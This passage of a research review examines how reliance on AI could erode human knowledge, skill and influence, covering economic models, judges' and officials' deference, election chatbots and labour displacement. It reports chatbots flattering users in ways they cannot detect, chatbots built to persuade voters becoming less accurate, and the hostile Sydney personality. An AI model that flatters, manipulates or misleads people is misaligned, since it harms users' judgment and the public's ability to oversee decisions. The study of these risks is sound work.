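Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is the uncertainty added by changes in the world. If effort stops, X shrinks towards zero.

Whether knowledge can collapse like this depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this sensitivity an elasticity. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about 34 per cent.

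When X is close to zero in the model, people need to make an effort proportional to X² to stop it from falling further. The effort they choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. For very small X, a higher power gives a smaller number, so people do too little whenever the elasticity is above the critical value of 4.

Above an elasticity of 4, a society can keep its general knowledge only if it starts with enough; otherwise it loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed, and beyond a certain accuracy, society loses its general knowledge no matter how much it had at first. Below an elasticity of 4, knowledge does not collapse this way, but more accurate AI still reduces it.

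More accurate AI can therefore make people worse off, even though each of them is right to use it. Better advice improves their decisions directly, but by less once the advice is already good. Meanwhile, general knowledge becomes scarcer, and each further loss does more damage. Under a mild condition on what people know at the start, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the loss eventually outweighs the gain. People ignore this loss when deciding how much effort to make, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is negligible.

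The most beneficial level of AI accuracy may be close to the level that causes collapse. As the number of people sharing knowledge grows very large, the best accuracy approaches 1/α times the level that causes collapse, where α describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. This kind of collapse requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the dangerous level, which would leave a regulator aiming for it little room for error.

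Acemoglu and colleagues cite the programming forum Stack Overflow, where activity fell after programmers began taking their questions to chatbots, as evidence that people are already contributing less. The decline fits the model, but it doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge was lost, because many of the missing questions may have been routine ones already answered elsewhere.

### The missing older generation

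Every generation in the model consists of identical people who live for one period and choose once how much effort to make. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies also have older people who preserve and pass on what they know. The name comes from research in evolutionary anthropology suggesting that long human lives evolved partly because women past childbearing age helped younger relatives survive. The older people Robbins describes work for the sake of their dependants and apprentices, or for their reputation, so AI advice does not remove their reason to make an effort. Robbins argues that even a small number of them would stop general knowledge from falling to zero.

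Robbins is right about the mathematics. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady supply of new knowledge that does not depend on people's effort, which eliminates the state with no knowledge. In their version AI supplies this knowledge, but older experts would have the same effect in the equation.

The supply may still be too small to preserve much. In the same extension, more accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge, although no longer to zero. Older experts also had to learn their profession when they were young, and if today's trainees let AI do the work they would have learned from, fewer experts will replace those who retire. Robbins and Acemoglu et al. both cite a study by Ide (2025), in which automating entry-level tasks slows long-term growth because novices no longer learn from experienced colleagues.

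The objection is stronger when applied to institutions. Universities pay people to produce general knowledge, and medical schools require years of study regardless of what a student expects to gain from each extra hour. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such professional standards make effort less sensitive to rewards, which makes collapse less likely. The danger is greatest for knowledge that nobody has the job of maintaining, such as tips programmers exchange in their spare time.

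### Thresholds and unchecked errors

In simulations by Park and colleagues, human skill collapses when AI reaches about 85 per cent of human ability. Average skill stays above 0.80 when AI is below 80 per cent, but falls to 0.59 at 85 per cent and 0.16 at 90 per cent. Recovery is very slow because people need some skill to relearn the rest.

The 85 per cent threshold comes from simulations of 100 people, not from the equations alone. In the equations, a fully skilled population that uses no AI is stable until AI matches human ability. In the simulations, the population collapses earlier because random events push some people into dependence and others follow. The threshold moved between 82 and 92 per cent as the researchers varied their assumptions, so its exact value depends on details that are difficult to measure, such as how strongly people imitate one another.

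In these simulations, practice reduced the loss of skill but did not prevent it. With AI at 90 per cent of human ability, reserving a fifth of tasks for unaided work nearly doubled final skill, from 0.16 to 0.31, but people still lost more than two thirds of their skill.

Reliance can also grow without any loss of skill. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes how different kinds of users change their habits with experience. People who mainly want to produce a lot of work quickly tend to trust the chatbot's fluent answers and stop checking them. They then discover few errors, so they have no reason to trust it less. More cautious users settle into checking whatever matters most.

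Hila argues that unchecked delegation can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Each user saves time by not checking, but together they lower the standard of information that everyone depends on. The account is plausible, given how confident Shaw and Nave's participants remained, but Hila leaves the rules for how users change their habits largely unspecified, so the model cannot be used to predict how many people would stop checking.

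### What lock-in depends on

The trap in the models by Frigerio and colleagues and by Lambiotte requires people to be short-sighted. At an AI benefit of 0.6 in the main example, someone who gave up AI and practised for long enough would earn close to 1 instead of 0.35. People in the model don't do this because they look only at current earnings. Real people often accept years of low pay to learn a skill, as apprentices and medical students do. If enough AI users did the same, the population could escape the trap. Patience would not solve the problem Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because one person cannot rebuild a whole society's knowledge.

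The feedback also depends on imitation. People in these models judge unaided work by other people's results, so as unskilled work spreads, everyone thinks less of working unaided. If they judged by their own results instead, experts would see no reason to switch to an AI worth 0.6. People who had already lost their skill could still get stuck relying on the AI, but their reliance would not encourage anyone else's.

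Finally, both models assume that expertise is of no help to people who use AI. In practice, a good lawyer may get better contracts out of a chatbot than a poor one does, because she asks for the right things and notices mistakes. Suppose that each unit of skill adds an amount g to the value of AI-assisted work. If AI users and unaided workers have the same average skill, the balance term becomes

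(b_h − g)(1 − η) − c.

In the main example, a g of 0.5 would reduce it from 0.75 to 0.25. If expertise helped AI users as much as it helped unaided workers, skill loss would give people no extra reason to use AI.

Very little in these models comes from data. Frigerio and colleagues and Lambiotte chose their values for illustration, and Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical. Park and colleagues did estimate how fast skills fade in four areas, including school mathematics and aviation, but they used a single result for each area, which a model with an adjustable rate of decay can always match. One of the four results was the fall in detection rates among 19 doctors, which may not have been a loss of skill.

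Park and colleagues also reproduced about 95 per cent of the variation in mathematics scores across 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. However, they used internet access to represent reliance on technology, and nearly all of those years came before ChatGPT. Anything else that changed as internet access spread could explain the same pattern. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of skill decay but not a threshold.

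Existing experiments allow a rough check on the simplest model. With b_h at 1, c at 0.25 and m at 0.002, it has two stable states only if long-term AI users lose at least 27 per cent of an expert's skill. If the model follows each person's skill separately and ρ is 1, they must lose about 53 per cent. The losses of 21 per cent among the doctors and 17 per cent among the students with GPT-4 are too small for lock-in at these values, but they were measured after only weeks of use or a few lessons, and the model concerns the loss after a very long time. With no crowding cost, a loss of 2 per cent would be enough in the simplest model. Nobody has measured the crowding cost, so the experiments cannot show whether lock-in is likely.

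### When AI is better than experts

Lock-in matters most while AI is worse than an expert. By the time AI clearly outperforms experts, the state in which almost everyone works unaided has disappeared, and people adopt AI whatever their history. In the main example, that state disappears at a benefit of about 0.925, slightly before AI-assisted work is as valuable as an expert's.

Because of crowding, people do not necessarily gain from using AI. At a benefit of 1.1, everyone uses AI and earns 0.85, less than the 1 they would earn if everyone were an expert. Each person had a reason to switch when AI use was still rare, but their combined choices made AI-assisted work less valuable. Universal reliance pays better than universal expertise only when the benefit exceeds 1.25. Beyond that point, people would no longer be trapped in reliance. Even a patient and well-informed person would choose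 it, because relearning the skill would not increase anyone's earnings, even in the long run. Unaided skill would still be useful for checking the AI's work and as insurance against its failure.

The results of Acemoglu and colleagues change most if AI itself produces general knowledge. They mention systems that taught themselves the board game Go, found faster ways to multiply matrices and proved theorems. A computer can check results in these areas, so AI can add reliable knowledge without human effort. If it adds enough, general knowledge could grow even as people learn less. The original argument is stronger in areas where checking is slow or expensive, such as how to manage a school or treat an unusual patient.

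Park and colleagues' model caps AI ability at the human level, so it cannot represent an AI that is better than people. By their measure, which compares AI and expert scores on four professional tests, GPT-4.1 had reached 96 per cent of that level in April 2025.

### Lost skill and lost influence

These models all end in lost skill, lost knowledge or lower standards of checking, which are different from lost influence. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, everyone wants only higher earnings, and the AI always does its job. Like Oberman's driver, who still chooses the destination, a population with no unaided skill could still get whatever it asked for.

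Reliance could reduce people's influence if they could no longer tell whether the AI had done what they asked, or if its owner could change the terms and they had no good way to leave. The gap between the benefit at which people adopt AI and the benefit at which they give it up roughly indicates how much power the owner might gain. In the simplest version of the main example, people adopt AI at a benefit of about 0.925 and give it up at about 0.325. Once they relied on it, the owner could raise prices enough to take nearly two thirds of that benefit before most of them returned to unaided work. In the version that tracks each person's skill, they would return after losing less than a fifth.

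## How effects on people could reach institutions

An electricity company has a similar hold over its customers. Most households could not generate their own electricity and would pay much more than they do now rather than go without it. Yet they keep some influence over the company, because a regulator may cap its prices, courts hear complaints against it, and voters can remove the government that appointed the regulator. A patient depends just as heavily on a surgeon, but can ask for a second opinion, refuse the operation or sue afterwards. Sharma and colleagues add that medical institutions train doctors in ethics, including respect for patients' choices.

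Dependence on AI would therefore make people lose their influence only if protections like these failed too. People might not notice that the AI had stopped doing what they wanted, and so have no reason to object. Or they might notice but be unable to switch to something else or change the terms.

Effects on individuals matter here because people operate society's protections. If the staff of an energy regulator ask a chatbot whether a price rise is justified and accept whatever it answers, the regulator still exists but gives customers no protection that the chatbot wouldn't. The psychological route depends on this kind of deference being widespread among institutional staff, voters, and people who organise with others.

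### Officials, judges and professionals

Professionals are using AI more. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily use for work in the United States rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025. Some of this use is in legislatures, but a politician who edits a chatbot's draft speech until it matches their own opinion has not deferred to the chatbot.

Two American court cases from 2025 come closer to deference. Federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate each issued a ruling with serious errors, such as made-up quotations, and withdrew it after lawyers in the case spotted them. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, the judges explained that an intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Neither draft had gone through the usual checks.

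Similarly, an Australian government department published a report on the welfare system that year that cited nonexistent works. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the report partly with AI. An academic noticed the false references, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

In all three cases, outsiders caught what the institution had missed. The lawyers had clients who stood to lose, and the academic knew the literature. Someone whose benefit claim fails because of an AI error may have no lawyer and no way of knowing about the error. Nobody knows how many such errors go unnoticed, because the known cases are the ones somebody caught.

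Experiments have tested how well people check machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Skitka and colleagues (1999) on automated aids for flying. People followed recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked their instruments less when they had the aid. A 2020 study found that dermatologists, despite their expertise, became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

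Deference does not always grow, however. The same work cites Stevenson's (2018) study of Kentucky judges who received a computer's estimate of each defendant's risk. The judges at first moved their decisions towards the tool's recommendations, then drifted back. Years of experience may have given them firm habits that a new employee who has always worked with AI would lack.

The harm from poor checking depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year with an AI that gets 5 per cent of them wrong, or 500 claims. If the officials who review its decisions catch four errors in five, 100 wrong decisions get through, compared with 400 if they accept four errors in five, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they consulted a chatbot. Officials working without the AI might get 10 per cent wrong, or 1,000 claims, so claimants could be better off on average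 with the AI even if the review is careless.

They could still lose influence. For example, parliament might change the rules to help people with two part-time jobs, while the AI goes on applying the old rules. Officials who check its decisions would notice, but those who don't would approve hundreds of refusals that parliament meant to prevent, and the agency's overall accuracy may barely change.

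Officials and judges working without AI are also an imperfect standard for comparison. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes evidence that judges are biased against people from other groups and influenced by irrelevant numbers. In asylum and immigration cases, outcomes vary enormously between judges, even when courts assign the cases at random. An applicant's outcome may depend on which judge they get, which is hardly a form of public influence worth preserving. AI could make such decisions more consistent, but people outside the court would still need to be able to find out how it decided and change the rules it followed.

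How people review AI also depends on their working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that reviewers need to know that they may overrule the system, and to be able to do so without damaging their careers. They also need training that includes cases where the system is wrong, and need to see how confident it is and why. An official with a target of 40 files an hour may approve everything because reading the files would take too long. The chatbot has not changed this official's mind about anything, even though the approvals look like deference, and a lower target might solve the problem within a week.

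### Voters

Few Americans relied on chatbots in the November 2026 midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Twenty-one per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and only 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for.

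Actual use was probably lower. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, found that 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of these, 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. The AP-NORC figures are higher partly because they include people who only planned to use AI.

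Even 3 per cent of voters could matter in a close race. In an election with a million voters, that is 30,000 people. If a bias shared by the main chatbots moved one in 20 of them from one candidate to the other, 1,500 votes would change sides, shifting the margin by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. That would be enough to decide some local elections but few national ones.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic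 objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and got similar results.

Other tests produced quite different rates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found that 29 per cent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but more than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. It judged that 12 per cent could mislead voters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections. The nonprofit's test found clear factual errors in 5.1 per cent of answers across all its questions. The tests used different questions,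 chatbots and definitions of an error, so they don't give a single error rate.

These rates also don't show that chatbots left voters worse informed, because none of the tests measured what the same people would have believed without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time, which one expert thought would be an excellent result for students using a search engine. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their choices in official records. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have guessed.

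A voter can ask a chatbot for a list of candidates without deferring to it. When NPR reporters posed as voters with different politics, all five chatbots they tried refused at first to recommend candidates, but four provided lists after the "voter" claimed to be in a hurry. The lists matched the political preferences each voter had stated. A person who opposes gun control and gets an accurate list of candidates who also oppose it loses no influence over the result and may gain some.

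The danger is that campaigns could influence chatbots' answers without voters seeing it. Campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat, and an expert quoted by NPR warned that answers may reflect who worked hardest to get into them. Velez likewise expects chatbots to favour more vocal candidates, a bias that would be the same for everyone who asks about a given race. It would matter most in minor contests, where voters have few other sources. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), one Californian said he might use AI for these races.

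Chatbots can also persuade people when someone instructs them to. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people in three countries talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely supporters of Donald Trump about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposing voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

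These experiments measured the effect of chatbots built to argue for one side. A company that secretly built a popular chatbot this way could affect many voters, although researchers who test chatbots for political bias might expose it. Participants had to sit through the argument, whereas in ordinary life people can close the app, and they also hear from the other side.

In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 66 per cent said they were unlikely to consider information factual because an AI had verified it, and only 9 per cent said they were very likely to. Just 20 per cent said it was easy to check whether information from AI was accurate. But people don't always behave as they say, and their scepticism may fade with use. A survey of 5,154 adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, suggests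 that confidence rises faster than knowledge with AI use, though it compared users with non-users and so does not establish that AI caused the confidence.

### Members of associations

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours one September evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT rather than with a friend or relative. The conversation helped him with voting and may also have replaced human contact, but this is a single case, and he might otherwise have gone through the ballot alone.

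Trade unions, tenants' groups and political parties depend on people talking to one another. Suppose every flat in a building has damp. If the tenants complain to each other on the stairs, they learn that their landlord ignores all of them, and they may decide to withhold rent together. If they each ask a chatbot instead, they may all get excellent letters of complaint, but the landlord can deal with them one at a time.

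Researchers have measured only the beginning of this sequence. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with a flattering chatbot felt less need to talk to anyone else about it, but using such a chatbot for three weeks did not reduce the time people spent with others. The trials cited here measured private relationships, not union membership, attendance at meetings or willingness to protest. The claim that chatbots weaken collective action is therefore an inference from small changes in how people feel about their friends.

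The inference could also fail, because a chatbot could help the tenant organise. It could suggest asking the neighbours whether they have damp too, then write the leaflet and explain the law on withholding rent. Organising is hard partly because it takes time and skill that most people don't have, and AI could reduce the need for both. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor who studies technology and democracy, suggested to Marketplace that people use chatbots to question their own views and prepare for conversations with neighbours. Researchers could test which effect is larger by giving chatbots with different instructions to members of several hundred tenants' groups and counting how many attend the next meeting.

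### The displacement route

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if every tenant, voter and judge thinks as clearly as ever. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies these things more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people.

People have economic influence mainly because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because they work. US consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, so firms mostly produce what households want. Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI can undercut those that don't. CBS News describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer whose owner likes the staff but has to dismiss them after a competitor buys robots, because customers want the cheapest hammer. Once this has happened in most industries, households have less to spend and producers respond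 less to what they want.

People who expect AI to replace human workers might make it happen sooner. A student who expects AI to do a job in ten years has less reason to train for it, and a firm has less reason to train anyone. Both then rely on AI earlier than they otherwise would. Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection in which wages grow while AI takes over some tasks and makes the remaining human work more valuable, then fall sharply before AI has taken over every task.

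When earlier machines replaced workers, new jobs appeared. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move into work that needed broader judgment. AI may learn the new jobs as fast as they appear. The main uncertainty in the economic argument is whether it can do so for all work, including work where customers want to deal with a person.

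Culture has a similar protection because ideas need people to hold them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them or lose out to communities with better ideas. This has put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting belief can be. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise material for each other, so some ideas could spread without benefiting people.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the press wrote about it, and the text ended up in the data that developers used to train later models. Some unrelated models now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and companies adjust their products to prevent it. Sydney also spread because people found it fascinating, so it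 is an example of AI helping to preserve a cultural pattern rather than of a culture that no longer needs people.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state starts from its need for taxes and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police and an automated army, to resemble a rentier state. It would also have less to fear from protest, because it could predict unrest and suppress it without relying on officers who might refuse.

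Two examples suggest that laws and habits can preserve people's influence after the original reason for it has weakened. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. Retired people do little paid work and pay less tax on earnings, but politicians in many countries court them because they vote. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and retired people live among others whom the state needs. No country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone, so these examples can't show whether people would keep their influence in that case.

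If the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI and sharing out the money, people could become richer but have less power. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it taxed AI instead, it would need their goodwill less, while they would have to worry about losing its payments. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "shifting the burden" for this process, in which people give up economic leverage and come to rely entirely on the state's goodwill.

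### Labour's share of income

If displacement were far advanced, workers would receive a shrinking share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 per cent and say it has been stable for over a century. Another common measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, is roughly half of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country.

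The higher figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, while the lower one counts only employees, so the gap between them does not mean that labour's share has suddenly fallen. The share has declined on several measures, but the decline began long before chatbots. Economists have blamed offshoring, weaker trade unions, older forms of automation and the growth of a few very profitable firms.

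The AI boom could also lower labour's share without replacing any workers. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 50. If AI and chip companies make an extra 2 in profit while everyone keeps the same job at the same pay, labour's share falls to 50/102, or 49.0 per cent. To detect displacement, economists would need to see pay and employment fall in jobs AI can do, relative to similar jobs it can't. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of workers and other capital.

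### Telling the routes apart

If the displacement argument is right, people could lose their influence even if chatbots had no bad effects on their users. In an imaginary country, people check what they read, see their friends and know what they want, but firms and the government replace nearly all of them with AI. These people can describe what is happening to them, but they have no bargaining power because nobody needs anything they could withhold.

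The second country bans replacing people with AI. Every judge, official, editor and soldier keeps their job, but they have all come to accept whatever AI recommends. Judges sign the rulings it drafts, and soldiers fire when it identifies a target. Voters can elect a new government, but its ministers ask the same AI what to do. The ban has not preserved anyone's influence, because the people in these jobs no longer affect what is decided.

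We can learn little about one country from evidence about the other. For example, a fall in wages would not show that judges had stopped reading their files. The remedies also differ, since better-designed chatbots might solve the second country's problem without helping the first.

In real institutions, these routes will overlap. An official who approves 40 files an hour is still employed, but the agency has replaced most of the job's thinking with AI. Giving the official more time would show which route is involved. If they start to catch errors, the workload was the problem. If they still approve everything, they have either come to defer to the AI or lost the skill to disagree with it.

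The routes can also reinforce each other. An agency whose staff approve 99.9 per cent of an AI's decisions will eventually question whether it needs them. Once it has dismissed most of them, the rest have too many files to check, and new recruits never learn to do the work unaided. Even harmless deference could therefore speed up displacement by making people look unnecessary.

### Teams of people and AI

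Sharma and colleagues' argument about teams of people and AI connects displacement and deference more specifically. If these teams outcompete people working alone, but the people in them leave choices about values to the AI, the effects of deference will spread through the economy as the teams displace those workers.

This might happen at a local newspaper. One reporter writes about the council without a chatbot and chooses stories she thinks readers ought to know about. Another asks a chatbot what to cover and publishes its drafts with few changes. He produces more articles at the same cost, so the owner hires more reporters like him. Council coverage could then become less of a priority without anyone ordering the change, and without any of the reporters being unhappy or deluded.

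Speed alone can drive such a change. If teams' higher output makes the ratio of teams to unaided workers in an industry grow by 20 per cent a year, teams would go from doing a tenth of the work to nine tenths in about 24 years. At 50 per cent a year, it would take about 11 years. The calculation doesn't include whose values the work expresses, and this may not affect the market either if buyers can't tell.

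The result may be different if buyers notice the faults in the work. Suppose the teams produce 20 per cent more, but customers value each piece 20 per cent less because it is bland or misrepresents its author. The teams' output is then worth 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times that of unaided workers, so they lose the competition. The argument therefore applies best where buyers don't notice the faults or don't pay less because of them. For example, readers may not notice that nobody wrote an article about the council.

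The data on Claude give this argument only limited support. Disempowerment potential was rare in conversations about software, where people with and without AI compete fiercely, and most common in those about relationships and lifestyle, where people do not usually compete for customers. Chatbots seem to take over people's value judgments mostly where this brings no competitive advantage. However, the ratings covered decisions that obviously involved a user's values, so they might have missed decisions like a reporter's daily choice of stories.

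Jakesch and colleagues showed that a biased AI writing assistant can shift the opinions in people's work, but they did not test whether such work outcompetes other work in a market. Researchers could test the whole argument by asking people what they care about, paying them to write for real readers with and without AI, and measuring how well the work sells and how well it matches what they said.

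### What could be measured

An institution could start by recording how often its staff overrule the AI, but this rate means little alone. Reviewers who overrule 2 per cent of decisions might be catching every error the AI makes, or they might be overruling it at random and missing the real errors. The institution could find out by adding cases it knows the AI got wrong, without telling reviewers. If they catch 150 out of 200, they are exercising judgment, but if they catch only 20, the review is mostly a formality. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

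Overruling the AI also has to change what happens. A caseworker may reverse a refusal, but an automated fraud check may stop the payment the next day. The agency would need to follow overruled cases to the end and count how many people received what the caseworker decided. There may be few individual decisions to overrule where people only monitor the AI and step in when something looks unusual, or where they set its goals and review its overall results. A better test in those cases is to change the goal and see whether the outcomes change accordingly. If a minister tells an agency to give priority to families with young children, and those families' waiting times do not change, the minister has little influence, even if many people sit on the oversight board.

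Kulveit and colleagues suggest society-wide indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These would measure how much AI does, but not whether people could change the result. For example, a company may let AI choose its suppliers but still have a director who reviews the list and removes some of them.

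The most direct test of whether an institution could take its decisions back from AI is to switch the AI off for a while. A tax office might process a random sample of returns without it for a week each year. An office that took three times as long could still manage in an emergency. If the work stopped altogether, the cause could be lost skill or displacement. Training might fix the problem if the office had plenty of staff who no longer knew how to assess a return, but not if displacement had left it with three capable assessors for two million returns.

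## What could stop the effects from growing

If a tax office tries a week without AI and finds that its work stops, it can still hire and train assessors. Users, companies, voters and courts also sometimes notice a harm and act against it. If they act early enough, chatbots' effects on individuals may never add up to a lasting loss of human influence.

Growth can end in three ways, which arguments about AI often treat as one. It can level off, as car ownership does when almost everyone who wants a car has one, though the traffic jams remain. It can reverse, as a toy craze does when children get bored with the toy faster than others take it up. Or governments can intervene, as they did when they banned lead in petrol after decades of use.

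A simple model shows the difference between levelling off and dying out. Let x be the share of officials who accept whatever a chatbot recommends. Others pick up the habit from them at a rate r, and people drop it at a rate k. The share then changes at a speed of

dx/dt = r x(1 − x) − k x.

The factor (1 − x) slows growth as the habit spreads, because fewer people are left to pick it up. If r is 0.5 a year and k is 0.2, the share settles at 1 − k/r, or 60 per cent. If k is 0.6 instead, people drop the habit faster than others pick it up, and it dies out. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate.

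An effect that levels off can still do a lot of damage. If 60 per cent of officials deferred to the same chatbot, they would form a majority on almost three quarters of randomly chosen committees of nine. Deliberate action could reverse the effect. If a reform raised k from 0.2 to 0.6 when the share was 60 per cent, the share would fall to 30 per cent in just over two years and to 10 per cent in about eight.

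Unlike a permanent reform, a public backlash would grow and shrink with the problem. If k starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 for every 10 per cent of officials who defer, the share who defer settles at 30 per cent instead of 60. A stronger backlash would lower the share further, but never to zero, because people lose interest as the problem shrinks. Ending the habit altogether would take something that keeps working after the anger has faded, such as a law or a professional rule.

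This model also assumes that the habit is equally easy to drop no matter how many people have it. In the models of lost skill, stopping gets harder as people lose practice, so the same reform might come too late.

### Missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only reinforcing feedback, which makes matters worse. He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh (2025), in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. People do little about this in either scenario, and Jedlička thinks history makes such passivity unlikely.

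People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. But a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to restrict it long before it was able to, which would stop the prediction from coming true. Jedlička calls an upheaval of this kind a "social singularity". Expectations can also speed up displacement, as when students stop training for jobs they expect AI to do.

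Beliefs have more effect once people organise around them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička suggests that resistance could be stronger this time because AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

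These examples show that people resist, but not that they usually win. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the mills kept mechanising. The writers did better because the studios needed them for scripts, but the writers would lose that bargaining power if AI could write equally good ones. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect a state with automated police and soldiers to be able to suppress it.

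Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly because countries have different institutions. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to happen despite all these differences. A country that kept people in charge could also show others that it was possible. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one system spreads to others. For instance, if one country requires a person to approve every loan, its banks may lose business to foreign competitors that approve loans in seconds, and then lobby to abolish the rule.

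Jedlička's last mechanism is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. A teenager whose AI tutor monitors everything and gives constant instructions might rebel against it. But a flattering chatbot gives its users little to rebel against, because it tells them they are right and leaves the decision to them. Jedlička accepts that people could also become attached to AI. He describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. He expects some people to defend AI and others to oppose it, perhaps violently.

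Jedlička's critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance will succeed. He doesn't specify when each mechanism would be strong enough to matter. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that people survived. Societies have escaped many technological traps before, but none involved a technology that could outthink them. He allows that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it.

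### Users who notice

People often change a habit after it harms them, but only if they notice the harm. The ratings of Claude suggested that users who have adopted a false belief may not see anything to regret.

Flattery is particularly hard to notice. Participants in experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 judged flattering and non-flattering chatbots equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*. The chatbots rarely told people outright that they were right, but supported them in neutral, academic language. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that flattery's effect was no weaker when the chatbot used a machine-like tone or the researchers told participants that the answer came from an AI.

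Most of the daily users Beacock and colleagues interviewed were very sceptical of AI's effects on society, and many feared becoming dependent on it themselves, but they did not plan to use it differently. One woman in Singapore said that AI saved her enough time for two-hour lunches with her colleagues, but she worried that it was becoming "too convenient" and that she might stop trying to improve herself. The chatbot may have strengthened her ties with other people while making her more dependent on it in practical ways.

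A German lawyer in the same study worried that people would think her lazy for using AI. This kind of embarrassment can slow the spread of AI use, but it probably weakens as more people use AI, since a lawyer whose colleagues all use chatbots has little reason to feel ashamed of doing the same. Stigma is therefore an unreliable way to limit how much people rely on AI.

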